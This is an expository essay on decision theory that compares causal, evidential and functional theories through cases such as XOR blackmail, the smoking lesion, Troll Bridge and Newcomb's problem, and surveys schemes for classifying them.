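The name comes from "exclusive or", the logical operation that gives "true" when exactly one of two statements is true. An agent disposed to pay the $1,000 gets the letter only if her house has no termites, and an agent disposed to refuse gets it only if her house has them. Termites cost either agent $1,000,000.

Say that the agent gives termites a 1 per cent chance before any letter arrives. Her expected losses are:

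Pay: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990

Refuse: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

An FDT agent compares these two figures and refuses to pay. Agents following updateless EDT or updateless CDT also refuse, since her policy neither causes termites nor is evidence of them. *Cheating Death in Damascus* reaches the same verdict, but its formula counts a $1,000 loss for the paying agent even when there are termites. An infallible predictor would not send her a letter in that case, so the advantage of refusing is slightly smaller than the formula implies.

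An evidential agent who has received the letter instead compares paying $1,000 and having a sound house with refusing and losing $1,000,000 to an infestation, so she pays.

Her payment and the termites were independent before the letter came. They became correlated when she learned that it had come, because both affect whether it comes. An evidential agent would have spent up to $990 beforehand to bind herself to refuse, so the problem comes from conditioning on her act after updating on the letter. A causal agent also updates on the letter but refuses to pay, because she holds her credence in termites fixed while she compares her acts.

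Updateful FDT can pay or refuse, depending on whether the agent updates on the letter before or after she supposes an output. If she updates first and then holds her credence in termites fixed while she supposes different outputs, paying gains her nothing, so she refuses. If she supposes an output first and then updates, she concludes that the house is sound if she pays, so she pays. The order makes no difference to an ordinary causal agent, because what she has seen is never an effect of the act she is considering. MacDermott and colleagues expect updateful FDT to disagree with EDT here, and TDT updates first, so "refuse" is the natural entry.

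The self-locating agent nearly always refuses too. Suppose the predictor always simulates her reading the letter before deciding whether to send it, and she cares only about the original's money. If she expects to refuse, paying can't help the original. If she expects to pay, she will still prefer to refuse unless she thought termites were more than two-thirds likely before the letter. Above that threshold, if the simulation refused, the predictor would send letters to infested houses more often than he would otherwise have sent them to sound ones. The original would pay each time, so paying is also stable, though refusing is still the better policy.

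In a different kind of blackmail, CDT agrees with EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who can start a program that will publish a secret unless the agent sends her $1,000. Publication would cost the blackmailer and the agent $1,000,000 each, and the blackmailer starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Once the program is running, causal and evidential agents both pay. A functional agent refuses if the blackmailer wrongly predicts payment less than one time in a thousand. With an error rate of 0.0009, the agent expects to lose $900 by refusing and $1,000 by paying. The agent's disposition affects how often she faces the $1,000,000 loss, whereas in XOR blackmail it affects only when a letter comes.

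### What each theory needs in order to match FDT

CDT, EDT and FDT agree when everything correlated with the agent's act is an effect of that act. CDT also agrees with FDT about the gene, the lesion and XOR blackmail, where supposing a different output gives the agent no reason to give up the extra money. Newcomb's problem is the simplest case where CDT and FDT disagree.

Updateless CDT needs only one further condition to match FDT on all seven problems, which is that whatever the agent sets must physically cause her copy's choice. This condition holds if she counts their shared source code as her policy, but it fails when two programmers independently write the same code.

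Updateful FDT can't agree with FDT on every problem in the list, whatever we assume about copies or predictors, because it takes the visible million as given in transparent Newcomb and tails as given in counterfactual mugging. The two theories are sure to agree only when the agent's response to an observation affects neither her chance of making that observation nor what happens to her if she makes a different one.

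EDT fails on the same two problems, and on XOR blackmail too. Updateless EDT gets all three right and differs from FDT only on the gene and lesion problems. MacDermott and colleagues call it "probably an adequate substitute" for FDT because the two seem to diverge only in problems whose coherence is doubtful, such as the smoking lesion. Updateless EDT also has a practical advantage, since it needs only ordinary correlations and no theory of what would follow if a function returned a different output.

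A causal agent who is unsure whether she is the original or a simulation must meet further conditions to match FDT. Every predictor must run a faithful simulation of her, and the simulation must want the same outcome as the original. The policy that would be best to adopt in advance is always stable for her, but a worse one may be stable too, so she must also settle on the right one. She never matches FDT in a true Prisoner's Dilemma, because there she and her copy want different outcomes.

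CDT's successor makes the same choices as FDT if every predictor and copy derives from the rewritten agent and the rewrite came before any relevant observation. They choose differently in an ordinary Newcomb's problem if the predictor scans the agent at eleven and the rewrite happens at noon, because the prediction is based on the agent before the rewrite.

Pragmatic FDT matches FDT if the agent finds a mapping wherever FDT recognises a shared function and compares policies from before her observations, except that its causal baseline can still make the two differ in Newcomb's problem. If a pragmatic agent starts out 99 per cent sure that box B is full, she takes both boxes unless she thinks it at least 10 per cent likely that the predictor simulated her. A functional agent takes only box B once that probability reaches about 0.1 per cent.

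The modifications therefore do not all lead to FDT. They disagree when the two independently written programs are identical and play a Prisoner's Dilemma. FDT, updateful FDT, pragmatic FDT and both evidential theories recommend cooperating. CDT, updateless CDT and the successor recommend defecting, and so does self-locating CDT for a selfish agent. Each of these last four needs a causal route from what the agent changes to what her copy does, and there is none when the programs were written independently.

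### The tickle defence

Evidential agents might still reach FDT's answers, or CDT's, by learning about themselves. Defenders of EDT have long made a related argument, the tickle defence, about the smoking lesion. They argue that if a lesion makes people smoke, it must do so through something the agent can notice, such as a craving or "tickle". The craving is already evidence of the lesion, and once she has taken it into account, smoking gives her no further evidence of it. Ellery Eells developed the best-known version of the argument.

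Suppose that noticing the craving makes her 70 per cent confident that she has the lesion. Her chance of escaping cancer is then the same whether she smokes or not:

0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.99 = 0.304

Refraining is worth $304,000 and smoking $305,000, so she smokes. But the defence also applies to Newcomb's problem. If the predictor based its prediction on an inclination that she can also detect, her choice gives her no new evidence about box B, and she takes both boxes.

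Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the smoking lesion problem is unfair to EDT. If an evidential agent lived among other evidential agents, none of them would smoke, so smoking could not be correlated with the lesion. For the statistics to hold, she must live among people who decide differently from her, and she must not know that they do.

Philosophers disagree about whether deliberation gives an agent the self-knowledge the defence requires. Some have modelled deliberation as a process in which the agent's credences about her own act change step by step, and have used such models to argue that the defence fails. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger argues that a better account of deliberation leads to processes in which the defence works, but accepts that this will not reconcile the two theories in every case.

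Demski makes a stronger claim about agents that learn from experience. *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* records a 2021 conversation between researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT, and staff of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. In it, Demski says he thinks an evidential agent may take one box at first, because it starts out assuming that its choices are correlated with those of similar things. As the agent gets better at predicting its own choices, the predictor's forecast gives it less information. If the predictor knows no more about the coming choice than the agent does, the agent ends up taking both boxes, as a causal agent would.

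If the predictor knows the agent's choice better than the agent does, some correlation remains and the evidential agent takes one box. Demski thinks a causal agent that learned causal relations from experience would do the same, since no experiment it could perform would show that its choice doesn't cause the forecast. He grants that this is a contentious assumption about CDT. A causal agent who already knows that the boxes were filled yesterday can tell without an experiment that its choice doesn't cause the forecast.

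In *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*, Demski argues that EDT and CDT can agree even when an agent faces its copy, although the agent and the copy are working out the result of the same algorithm. He considers a causal graph with a node for that result, much like FDT's. If the agent knows itself well enough, he argues, it in effect already knows the value of the node, so its act is no longer evidence about the copy. EDT and CDT then both defect against the copy and take two boxes in Newcomb's problem.

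How closely EDT resembles FDT therefore depends on what the agent knows about herself. Suppose she knows her desires, her beliefs and the rule she follows, but has not yet worked out what the rule recommends. A lesion or a gene can influence her only through things she already knows, so her choice is no evidence of either. She smokes, and takes both boxes when the predictor reads genes. But a simulator or a copy works out the same result that she is still unsure of, so she takes one box when the predictor simulates her and cooperates with a copy. An updateless evidential agent in this position would match FDT on all seven problems.

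The position is hard to keep, because she gives up smoking if she knows less about her inclinations, and she defects against her copy if she knows her inclinations and also foresees her own choice. In the exchange, Demski suggests that she set aside some of what she knows when judging how far her choice correlates with other people's, which usually makes the correlation much stronger. But she would have to set aside her forecast of her own choice without also setting aside her craving, and Demski considers how much information to ignore a basic problem for updateless theories. FDT doesn't need this balance because its graph shows which things depend on the agent's function, but someone has to supply the graph.

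None of this helps an ordinary evidential agent with XOR blackmail. The tickle defence removes a correlation that comes from a common cause by letting the agent observe something between that cause and her act. In XOR blackmail, the correlation comes from her having already observed a common effect, the letter.

Scott Garrabrant, another MIRI researcher in the exchange, says that updateful EDT and CDT are easy to separate, for example with XOR blackmail. He thinks the updateless versions differ only for agents whose beliefs depart from the Bayesian ideal, because the tickle defence applies to ideal Bayesians. This claim can't be true of CDT with purely physical causes, since updateless CDT defects against an independently written twin and updateless EDT cooperates. The claim is more plausible for agents who treat themselves as algorithms, which Garrabrant considers a separate question. He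 adds that every real agent falls short of the ideal, so the choice between the two still matters in practice.

### Troll Bridge

An evidential agent can also go wrong by being too confident about what she will choose. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent who can take either $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit her brain and make her do the opposite of what she would have done, in which case she will need a $1,000 check-up. If she is almost certain that she will take the $1, then taking the $100 would be evidence that a ray has hit her, so she values it at −$900 and takes the $1. Causal and functional agents take the $100, because neither a choice nor a function's output affects whether a ray hits. An updateless evidential agent can take it too, since she conditions on her policy, which the ray does not change.

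In Troll Bridge, the possible fault is in the agent's own logic. Demski offers it as the case that really separates evidential from counterfactual reasoning, and *Troll Bridge* credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge, for a payoff of 10 if it gets across safely, or wade through a stream for a payoff of 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll will blow up the bridge and the agent will get −10.

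The agent reasons in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and is certain of everything provable from those axioms. It also follows a "chicken rule", which makes it take any act it is certain it will not take. The rule keeps it from being certain of its own choice, so expected utilities conditional on each act are always defined. Otherwise it takes the act with the higher conditional expected utility, and wades if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

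Let S be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that arithmetic proves S, and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent is certain of what arithmetic proves, so it values crossing at −10 and wading at 0.
3. It therefore didn't cross for the sake of expected utility, and must have crossed because of the chicken rule.
4. So the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
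5. Hence if arithmetic proves S, then S is true.

This reasoning can be carried out in arithmetic. By Löb's theorem, if arithmetic proves "if S is provable, then S is true", it also proves S. So arithmetic proves S, the agent becomes certain that crossing would be disastrous, and it wades.

The agent would wade even if the explosion reduced its payoff by only a millionth of a unit, and however unlikely it thought an inconsistency in its logic was, so it isn't weighing a risk. Yet if it crossed because it expected to gain by crossing, the troll would leave the bridge alone. The case resembles the smoking lesion, with inconsistent logic in place of the lesion. The inconsistency would make the agent cross and would separately cause the explosion, so the agent treats crossing as evidence of the inconsistency.

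One commenter on the post defends the agent by arguing that it shouldn't cross if crossing would show that its logic is unsound. The reply is that a chess player can't call a move insane before working out where it leads. Otherwise, she might avoid a good move just because it looks insane, even though it looks that way only because she avoids it.

Another worry is that the second step holds automatically only for an agent that already knows everything it could prove. According to the post, it is enough that the agent accepts the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one. In one version, a learning agent may cross safely many times, collecting 10 each time, and then discover the proof and never cross again. The argument does not apply to an agent that learns by trial and error without logical reasoning. If such an agent starts out optimistic enough about crossing, it keeps crossing.

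A functional agent can cross if its graph has no arrow from its output to the soundness of arithmetic. If ε is its credence that the troll will find a fault, it values crossing at:

10 × (1 − ε) − 10 × ε = 10 − 20ε

This is positive whenever ε is below one half. However, the verdict depends on leaving out that arrow, and FDT has no general method for deciding which arrows to draw from a mathematical fact.

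Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* explains the escape without assuming a particular graph. The third step fails if the agent's estimate of what would happen on crossing need not follow from what it has proved about crossing. The agent might have proved S, still estimate the value of crossing at 10, and cross for an ordinary reason. But a bookmaker exploits this same freedom when a causal agent's estimates differ from its conditional expectations.

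Demski proposes computing the two kinds of estimate separately but making them agree in every situation that actually arises. Suppose both estimates are 10 for crossing and 0 for wading. Under the supposition that arithmetic proves S, the conditional estimate for crossing falls to −10 while the other stays at 10, so the agent would still cross safely. The proof of S therefore fails, the conditional estimate never actually falls, and the bookmaker has no gap between the estimates to exploit. Demski has not built a theory that guarantees this agreement. Until someone does, Troll Bridge gives a reason to keep evidential and functional theories separate, even for agents that compare policies and ignore their observations.

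### The same verdict for different reasons

The number of matches in the table is a poor measure of how close two theories are. CDT agrees with FDT on three of the seven problems and EDT agrees with FDT on only two, but dropping the gene-based version would make the counts equal. The gene and lesion problems test almost the same thing, and adding more such cases would make CDT look closer to FDT without changing either theory.

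Even a complete match can be misleading. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes another version of the Death story, without the coin offer. The agent can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Anyone who dies on Olympus gets to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her. Surviving is again worth $1,000, so she gains $500 overall if she dies there and loses $1 if she survives.

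A causal agent will not climb Olympus because, wherever Death is waiting, she would do better in at least one of the two cities, Damascus or Aleppo. She therefore stays in one of them and dies with nothing. EDT and FDT both recommend the climb, since Death will be wherever she goes and she is rewarded only on Olympus.

Suppose that Death predicts her destination without studying her reasoning, using a gene that happens to match people's destinations almost perfectly. An evidential agent who can't detect her own inclinations still climbs, because climbing is evidence that Death is on Olympus. A functional agent takes Death's location as fixed and stays off the mountain. The two agents agreed in the original story because of how Death made his prediction, but we couldn't have learned this just from seeing them both choose Olympus.

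## Criteria for calling a theory causal, evidential or functional

A theory's verdicts alone are a poor basis for calling it causal, evidential or functional, because FDT agrees with EDT in Newcomb's problem but with CDT in the smoking lesion. The other criteria concern the agent's calculation: how she supposes that she takes an option, which variable she varies, what she lets change with it, and what information she uses.

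### Conditioning and intervening

The usual test is whether the agent conditions on her act or intervenes on it. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, makes this test exact with structural equations, which give each variable as a function of its direct causes and an error term for everything else that affects it. For a smoking lesion problem in which smoking may also cause some cancer, the equations are:

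lesion = f₁(e₁)

smoking = f₂(lesion, e₂)

cancer = f₃(lesion, smoking, e₃)

utility = f₄(smoking, cancer, e₄)

An agent is one setting of all the error terms, and a population is a distribution over such settings. Intervening on smoking means deleting the second equation and putting a fixed value for smoking into the others, which leaves the lesion unchanged. Conditioning on smoking means keeping all four equations and looking only at the people who smoke, who have the lesion more often than nonsmokers.

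Sjölander then adds a variable for the decision theory an agent follows and another for the agent's model of the world. The agent follows EDT if she picks the act that, in her model, has the highest average utility among people who do it. She follows CDT if she picks the act that would give the highest average utility if an outsider made everyone do it.

Both averages are taken over a population, so Sjölander proposes a third theory, "personal decision theory", in which the agent estimates what each act would give her in particular. Suppose 60 per cent of people would get a utility of 1 from smoking and 0 from abstaining, and the rest would get the reverse. If they all follow CDT as Sjölander defines it, they all smoke, and their average utility is 0.6. If they all follow personal decision theory and know their own cases, everyone gets 1. Most philosophers would call this third theory CDT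 with better information, since they let a causal agent use whatever she knows about herself.

Sjölander sees little point in separating causal from evidential utility for a single, fully specified agent. An act the agent does has the same result whether she chose it or someone else imposed it. If she knew everything about herself, she would know which act she was going to do, and the evidential value of any other act would be undefined. The difference between conditioning and intervening therefore matters only to an agent who is partly ignorant about herself.

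Whether CDT differs from EDT can also depend on timing. Fusco argues in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* that an agent's credences in conditionals about her own acts collapse into evidential probabilities once she updates on the act. Suppose a causal agent in Newcomb's problem has a credence of one half in "if I took both boxes, box B would be full", and then takes both. On the usual accounts, a conditional whose "if" part is true has the same truth value as its "then" part. Her credence in the conditional therefore drops to 0.01, her credence that the box is full given that she has taken both. For CDT to differ from EDT, she must use the credences she had before she learned what she was doing.

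### What "causal" refers to

A theory can ask what would happen if the agent acted differently without being causal, because the question has two readings. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow considers someone who has just taken both boxes in front of a perfect predictor and left with $1,000. On one reading, if she had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and she would have $1,000,000. On the other, the predictor would still have predicted two boxes and she would have nothing. Both statements can be true. We reach the first by reasoning back from the act to what must have led up to it, and the second, which CDT needs, by holding fixed everything except the act and what the act influences.

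Hedden (2023), in *Counterfactual Decision Theory*, argues that a theory built on counterfactuals is not CDT, and is better than CDT. He gives three kinds of case in which what an act causes differs from what counterfactually depends on it. In cases of overdetermination, an act causes a good outcome that would have happened anyway. Suppose you want a window broken, and someone has already thrown a rock that will break it. If you throw a rock too, yours will knock the other aside and break the window. Your throw would cause the breakage but gain you nothing, so you should save your energy. In cases of constitution, an act is itself the good outcome rather than a cause of it, as dancing is for someone who simply wants to dance. And if determinism is true, then had you acted differently, the past or the laws of nature would have been different, although your act cannot cause a change in either.

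Gallow replies that Hedden has the wrong causal relation in mind. If you throw the rock, your throw causes the window to break, which matters when deciding who should pay for it. But whether you throw has no influence on whether it breaks. Gallow argues that the "causal" in CDT refers to influence, and that the theory's founders all accepted a counterfactual formulation. They kept the word "causal" partly to include colleagues who analysed influence differently. Gallow grants that they sometimes wrote loosely, as if an agent should just look for the act with the best effects.

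Gallow denies that, under determinism, the past or the laws would have been different if the agent had acted differently, when the conditional is read causally. He adds that anyone who convinced him otherwise would also have convinced him that the act influences them. This makes it very hard for a theory to stop counting as causal, because whatever varies with the act, on the causal reading, then counts as something the act influences. A functional theorist could say the same about a copy's choice. To exclude FDT, the causal theorist needs an account of influence that does not start from the conditionals, such as one that requires a physical process.

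Hedden's theory differs from FDT, though both allow dependence without causation. Gallow points out that Hedden's preferred formula is the one Stalnaker suggested and Gibbard and Harper developed. This formula holds the prediction fixed, so Hedden's agent takes both boxes.

### When outside facts settle the act

Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, argues that whether an agent should follow EDT or CDT depends on what she believes about the causes of her act. In one of his cases, taken from Ahmed, an agent is certain that determinism is true and must either raise her arm or keep it down. Each act is a bet on the proposition P that yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws of nature guarantee that she will keep it down.

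| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Keep arm down | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

She can't affect the laws or yesterday's events, and raising her arm pays $9 more whether P is true or false, so the standard causal calculation favours raising it. But P is true exactly when she keeps it down, so she would lose $1 by raising it and win $1 by keeping it down. Ahmed and Kment both think she should keep it down.

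Kment says that an agent should hold fixed all the facts her decision does not affect, and evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with them. If those facts settle what she will do, then assuming that an act is compatible with them amounts to assuming that she performs it, and the calculation is evidential. If they leave both acts open, the calculation is causal. If she is unsure which, the value of an act is a weighted average of its evidential and causal values.

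Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99 per cent of the time, and the agent thinks box B is equally likely to be full or empty. If she is certain that outside facts do not settle her choice, then on Kment's theory taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. If she is certain that they do settle it, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000.

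For the cases in between, let q be her credence that outside facts settle her choice. Suppose she thinks herself equally likely to take one box or two, and the predictor equally accurate, whether or not they do. When she evaluates one-boxing, she sets aside the possibility that they settle on two-boxing, which lowers her credence that they settle anything from q to q/(2 − q). The same happens when she evaluates two-boxing. One-boxing is then better if:

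q/(2 − q) × $979,000 > (2 − 2q)/(2 − q) × $1,000

This holds when q is above about 0.002. Under these assumptions, an agent who gives determinism even a 1 per cent chance should take one box.

The theory treats "almost settled" and "settled" very differently, which is awkward. Suppose the agent is certain that outside facts make one of her acts 99 per cent likely, then 99.9 per cent, then 99.99 per cent. Two-boxing stays $1,000 better throughout. But once she is certain that those facts settle what she does, one-boxing is better by $979,000. Kment replies that the jump follows from evaluating each act on the assumption that it is possible, because that assumption tells her a great deal about box B when her act is settled and nothing when it is almost settled. This explains the jump, but it is still odd that the values change so much when the predictor is no more accurate than before.

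Kment's theory combines conditioning and intervening in proportions that depend on the agent's beliefs, so its place on the scale between the two varies. But it starts from the principle that the agent should hold fixed whatever her decision does not affect, and Gallow characterises causal theories by the same principle.

### Three published schemes

In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Garrabrant sorts theories into eight types by whether the agent conditions or intervenes, whether she updates on her observations, and whether she thinks of herself as a physical object or as an algorithm. An agent who thinks of herself as an algorithm takes herself to control its output wherever it runs. Garrabrant regards the FDT paper as mainly an argument for thinking of oneself this way, an option he thinks most decision theorists have not considered.

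Carlsmith asked whether this third distinction was just the difference between choosing an act and choosing a policy. Demski thought not. An agent cannot change her whole algorithm, he said, but she does control her policy, and she could see that she controls all her instances without seeing that she controls her policy. She would then do well in the ordinary Newcomb's problem and be baffled by the transparent version, where the predictor responds to what she would do on seeing a full box. Demski therefore divides the third distinction into three options:

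- "I am my one instance", where she evaluates an act by a single instance.
- "I am my instances", where she evaluates the same act by all of them.
- "I am my policy", where she evaluates whole policies.

With the other two distinctions, this gives twelve positions. None clearly fits an agent who evaluates policies but thinks of herself as a physical object. Carlsmith was unsure whether she would differ from an agent who thinks of herself as an algorithm. They do differ when two programmers independently write the same code, because the first agent defects against the other program and the second cooperates.

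MacDermott and colleagues use only two axes. One has three positions, evidential, causal and functional, and the other has two, updateful and updateless. Each of the six combinations has a formula for the agent to maximise:

- EDT: E[U | D = d, observations]
- CDT: E[U | do(D = d), observations], in a physical graph
- Updateful FDT: E[U | do(D = d), observations], in a logical graph
- Updateless EDT: E[U | POLICY = π]
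- Updateless CDT: E[U | do(POLICY = π)], in a physical graph
- FDT: E[U | do(POLICY = π)], in a logical graph

The causal and functional formulas are identical, and only the graphs differ. MacDermott and colleagues explain that a causal model must specify how to measure each variable and how to intervene on it. Intervening on a program's policy could mean changing one compiled copy or changing how the source code compiles everywhere. These are two different variables with the same name, so the test of which variable a theory sets is not independent of the test of what its arrows mean.

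Updateful FDT needs a further change to its graph. An arrow normally runs from the policy to the act, so an agent who sets her act cuts that arrow and leaves her copy unaffected. MacDermott and colleagues suggest reversing the arrow. Choosing an act then logically affects the policy, and through it the copy.

They drop "algorithm or physical object" as a separate axis because they think it makes no difference to an evidential agent. Her action here and now is evidence of what similar agents do in similar situations, and vice versa. The distinction then matters only to agents who intervene, and for them it is a choice between two notions of causation.

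The cosmic ray example suggests that the distinction can also matter to an evidential agent. She settles for $1 because her body taking the $100 would be evidence of a ray. Her function returning "take the $100" would not be evidence of a ray, so if she conditions on that output instead, she takes the $100. In the two-axis scheme, she can do this only by becoming updateless, even though she has no observation to ignore.

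The other axis combines choosing a policy with ignoring observations, so it cannot classify a causal agent who chooses policies and still updates. When Carlsmith asked for a case that distinguishes such agents from updateless ones, Demski gave counterfactual mugging.

The label "updateless" is also incomplete unless it specifies what the agent does not update on. In a comment on Schmied's July 2026 post *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, Dai notes that the early versions of his own theory, UDT, still update on mathematics. Suppose the psychologist in counterfactual mugging replaces the coin with the question of whether some distant digit of pi is odd or even. An agent using early UDT does not update on what she has seen, but once she has calculated the digit, she takes it as settled and refuses to pay. Dai meant his later version to fix this, but he does not find the fix very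 satisfying.

### Whether FDT is a kind of CDT

The LessWrong wiki's entry on causal decision theory (CDT) gives reasons both for and against classifying functional decision theory (FDT) as causal. It calls FDT "a decision theory and a causal one" because FDT applies CDT's intervention at a different point and works out only what follows causally from there. But it also warns that calling FDT a CDT, or a variant of it, will understandably confuse people, because the two give different advice on problems that CDT's advocates feel strongly about. In the entry's example, two instances of the language model Claude Opus 4.6 play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. CDT advises each instance to defect, even if it knows that most instances reason alike and make the same choice.

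Answering "yes" means classifying FDT by its method, while answering "no" means classifying it by its verdicts. MacDermott and colleagues also describe FDT as a version of CDT that chooses a decision rule and uses logical causation. *Cheating Death in Damascus* distinguishes the theories by limiting CDT to causation through "the physical dynamics of the universe". Most causal theorists use "causation" this way, and in that sense FDT is not a causal theory.

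A theory's use of Pearl's graphs isn't enough to classify it, because the graphs don't specify where an agent should intervene. *Decision theory*, a LessWrong post, describes three plausible ways for an agent to use them, one of which is TDT's.

Classifying FDT by its intervention would also exclude a version that its developers wanted to allow. According to a comment by Soares that the exchange reproduces, Dai does not endorse using causal graphs to reason about impossible outputs, and hopes instead for an approach based on conditioning under logical uncertainty. An agent using this approach does not yet know what her own program will return, so she assigns probabilities to its possible outputs, as she might to an uncalculated digit of pi, and asks what else is likely given each one. Soares recalls this disagreement as one reason Dai declined to co-author the FDT paper, and adds that he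 tried to make the paper's formalism general enough to include Dai's approach.

Rob Bensinger, who posted the exchange, says that FDT was intended to take no side between conditionals and counterfactuals. Yudkowsky and Soares chose a counterfactual presentation because they expected it to be easier to explain. The name would then cover a family of theories, some of them evidential, although the published formula contains a "do" operator.

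Different criteria can classify the same theory differently, as MacDermott and colleagues' treatment of UDT shows. They define a theory as evidential if it computes expected utility by conditioning, and they say that Dai intended UDT to be evidential. But they prefer to class UDT as functional, because it seems to share FDT's notion of dependence and to disagree with updateless EDT about the smoking lesion.

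People close to FDT also disagree about whether it must be updateless. Demski says that it may or may not be, and that "Updateful FDT is basically TDT". Bensinger doubts that the name was meant to be that broad, and takes it to cover only approaches like UDT. The formulas support Demski's comparison, since TDT updates on what the agent has seen and then intervenes on the output of a computation. MacDermott and colleagues, however, think that updateful FDT had not appeared in the literature before, and name Spohn's theory as somewhat similar. Spohn's agent also updates and takes one box, but her decision physically causes the prediction, so the arrows in the two theories' graphs mean different things.

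Some of this disagreement comes from different naming habits. Bensinger guesses that researchers around MIRI would sort ten decision algorithms into about eight theories, while a philosopher might sort them into two.

### Whether causation must run one way

Another reason to deny that FDT is causal is that the dependence between an agent's choice and her copy's runs both ways. If either had defected, the other would have too. *Cheating Death in Damascus* calls the outputs of their algorithms "subjunctively interdependent". If causation must run one way, this dependence cannot be causal.

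FDT does not have to draw an arrow between an agent's choice and her copy's, since both depend on the function F. Two thermometers in the same room agree just as symmetrically, and the temperature causes both readings. A functional agent sets F, which corresponds to the temperature. If she set only her own choice, the graph would leave her copy's unchanged.

MacDermott and colleagues' logical graph is harder to defend on this point. It has an arrow from the agent's policy to her copy's, but the copy would reverse that arrow if it drew the graph for itself. They mention in a footnote that one could treat the policies as causing each other, but they model the world from one agent's point of view. In Pearl's account, the direction of an arrow depends on what happens when someone intervenes on each variable, not on who draws the graph. So whether the theory passes the one-way test depends on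 which drawing is used.

A better reason for doubt is that F is a mathematical object. It has no date or location, and nobody can change it to see what follows. Sjölander's variable for an agent's decision theory, by contrast, is a fact about a person that education or regulation might alter.

In *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, Schmied argues that no one can defend FDT without saying what F is and how the agent is related to it. He returns to the predictor who threatens to publish a secret unless he gets $100, but supposes that the agent has had no chance to commit herself in advance and that the predictor did not simulate her in detail. Schmied sees three ways to make sense of refusing:

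- Other branches of reality exist, and by refusing she prevents the threat there.
- There is one reality, and by refusing she changes its past or makes her present situation impossible.
- She may be the abstract computation that determines whether the threat happens, rather than a person who has already received it.

He thinks the last of these is perhaps the most natural reading of FDT's graphs, where the decision function lies upstream of the physical world. Some defenders reply that every decision theory has agents imagine things that will not happen. Schmied answers that a causal agent never imagines making her own present situation impossible. Dai agrees that the FDT paper played down the metaphysics, and points out that his first post on UDT was explicit about it, describing an agent who cares about what happens in other programs or mathematical structures, whether or not they exist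 physically.

If agents were abstract computations with effects in the physical world, CDT would recommend FDT to any agent who knew she was one. A theorist who rejects this view of agents can still calculate with F, but needs another reason to act on the result.

### Acts and designs

Schmied's post on commitment theory quotes the complaint that FDT "is not playing the same game as CDT or EDT". If that is right, comparing them side by side would be odd. The complaint may mean that CDT and EDT evaluate acts, while FDT evaluates designs for agents.

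FDT's formula holds the function fixed and compares its possible outputs, so it does not fit this reading. The case for FDT fits better. Schwarz describes Yudkowsky and Soares as judging a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent who has it, which would mean they defend a theory about outputs by evaluating designs.

Sjölander distinguishes the two by imagining a policy-maker who can impose one decision theory on a whole population and wants the highest average utility. If the agents' models are correct and a theory affects utility only through the acts it produces, CDT always does at least as well as EDT, and personal decision theory does best.

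In Newcomb's problem, the latter condition can fail. The predictor might notice signs of the agent's decision theory in her eye movements, body language or neural activity. Let Δ be the amount by which imposing CDT instead of EDT would raise the probability that he forecasts two-boxing. If he is accurate enough for evidential agents to take one box, the policy-maker does better with CDT only when:

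Δ < $1,000 / $1,000,000 = 0.001

If the predictor relies only on age, sex and education, imposing a different theory on people does not change his forecast, and those who follow CDT get $1,000 more than those who follow EDT. If he can detect which theory people follow, those who follow EDT get much more. The policy-maker reasons causally, by intervening on the theory people follow, but may still choose EDT. Whether a theory evaluates acts or designs is therefore separate from whether it is causal or evidential.

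### Three theories with conflicting labels

Barnett's policy-based CDT, pragmatic FDT and the successor of CDT each get different labels from different criteria.

| Criterion | Policy-based CDT | Pragmatic FDT | Successor of CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | Mostly FDT's | Mostly FDT's | FDT's or CDT's, depending on dates |
| Conditions or intervenes | Intervenes | Stipulates that a matched process follows her choice, weighted by her credence in the match | Intervenes once, at the rewrite |
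| What the agent varies | Her policy for the present problem | Her policy and the matched process | The successor's whole policy |
| What links it to the outcome | Physical causation | A match between two processes | Physical causation |
| Updating | Ignores what she has seen since her policy originated | Not specified | Uses what it knew before the rewrite, and ignores later observations where that was the better policy |
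| What it evaluates | Acts, by way of policies | Policies, against a causal baseline | A design |

Policy-based CDT counts as causal if the test is whether a theory intervenes in a physical graph. It does not count as causal on Gallow's account, because a causal agent considers only what her choice influences, and her policy is a cause of her choice. Sjölander's definition also excludes it, since his CDT intervenes on the act. The closest thing to a policy in his equations is the variable for the agent's decision theory, which has its own arrow to the prediction. Barnett's agent asks roughly the same question about her own policy that Sjölander's policy-maker asks about a population's decision theory. MacDermott and colleagues would call the theory of Barnett's agent updateless CDT only if she also ignores what she has seen.

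Pragmatic FDT is named as a functional theory, but its agent follows CDT when she finds no usable mapping. When she finds one, the theory has two tests for whether the other process counts, and they can give different results. The first is whether the two processes match over a range of inputs. The second is whether the other process would change with hers, which is why the theory excludes genes. Two identical programs written by independent programmers match on every input, but rewriting one would not change the other. Pragmatic FDT cooperates in this case, so it must be relying on the match, which is closer to an evidential link than to a causal one. If it relied on the second test, it would defect, as policy-based CDT does.

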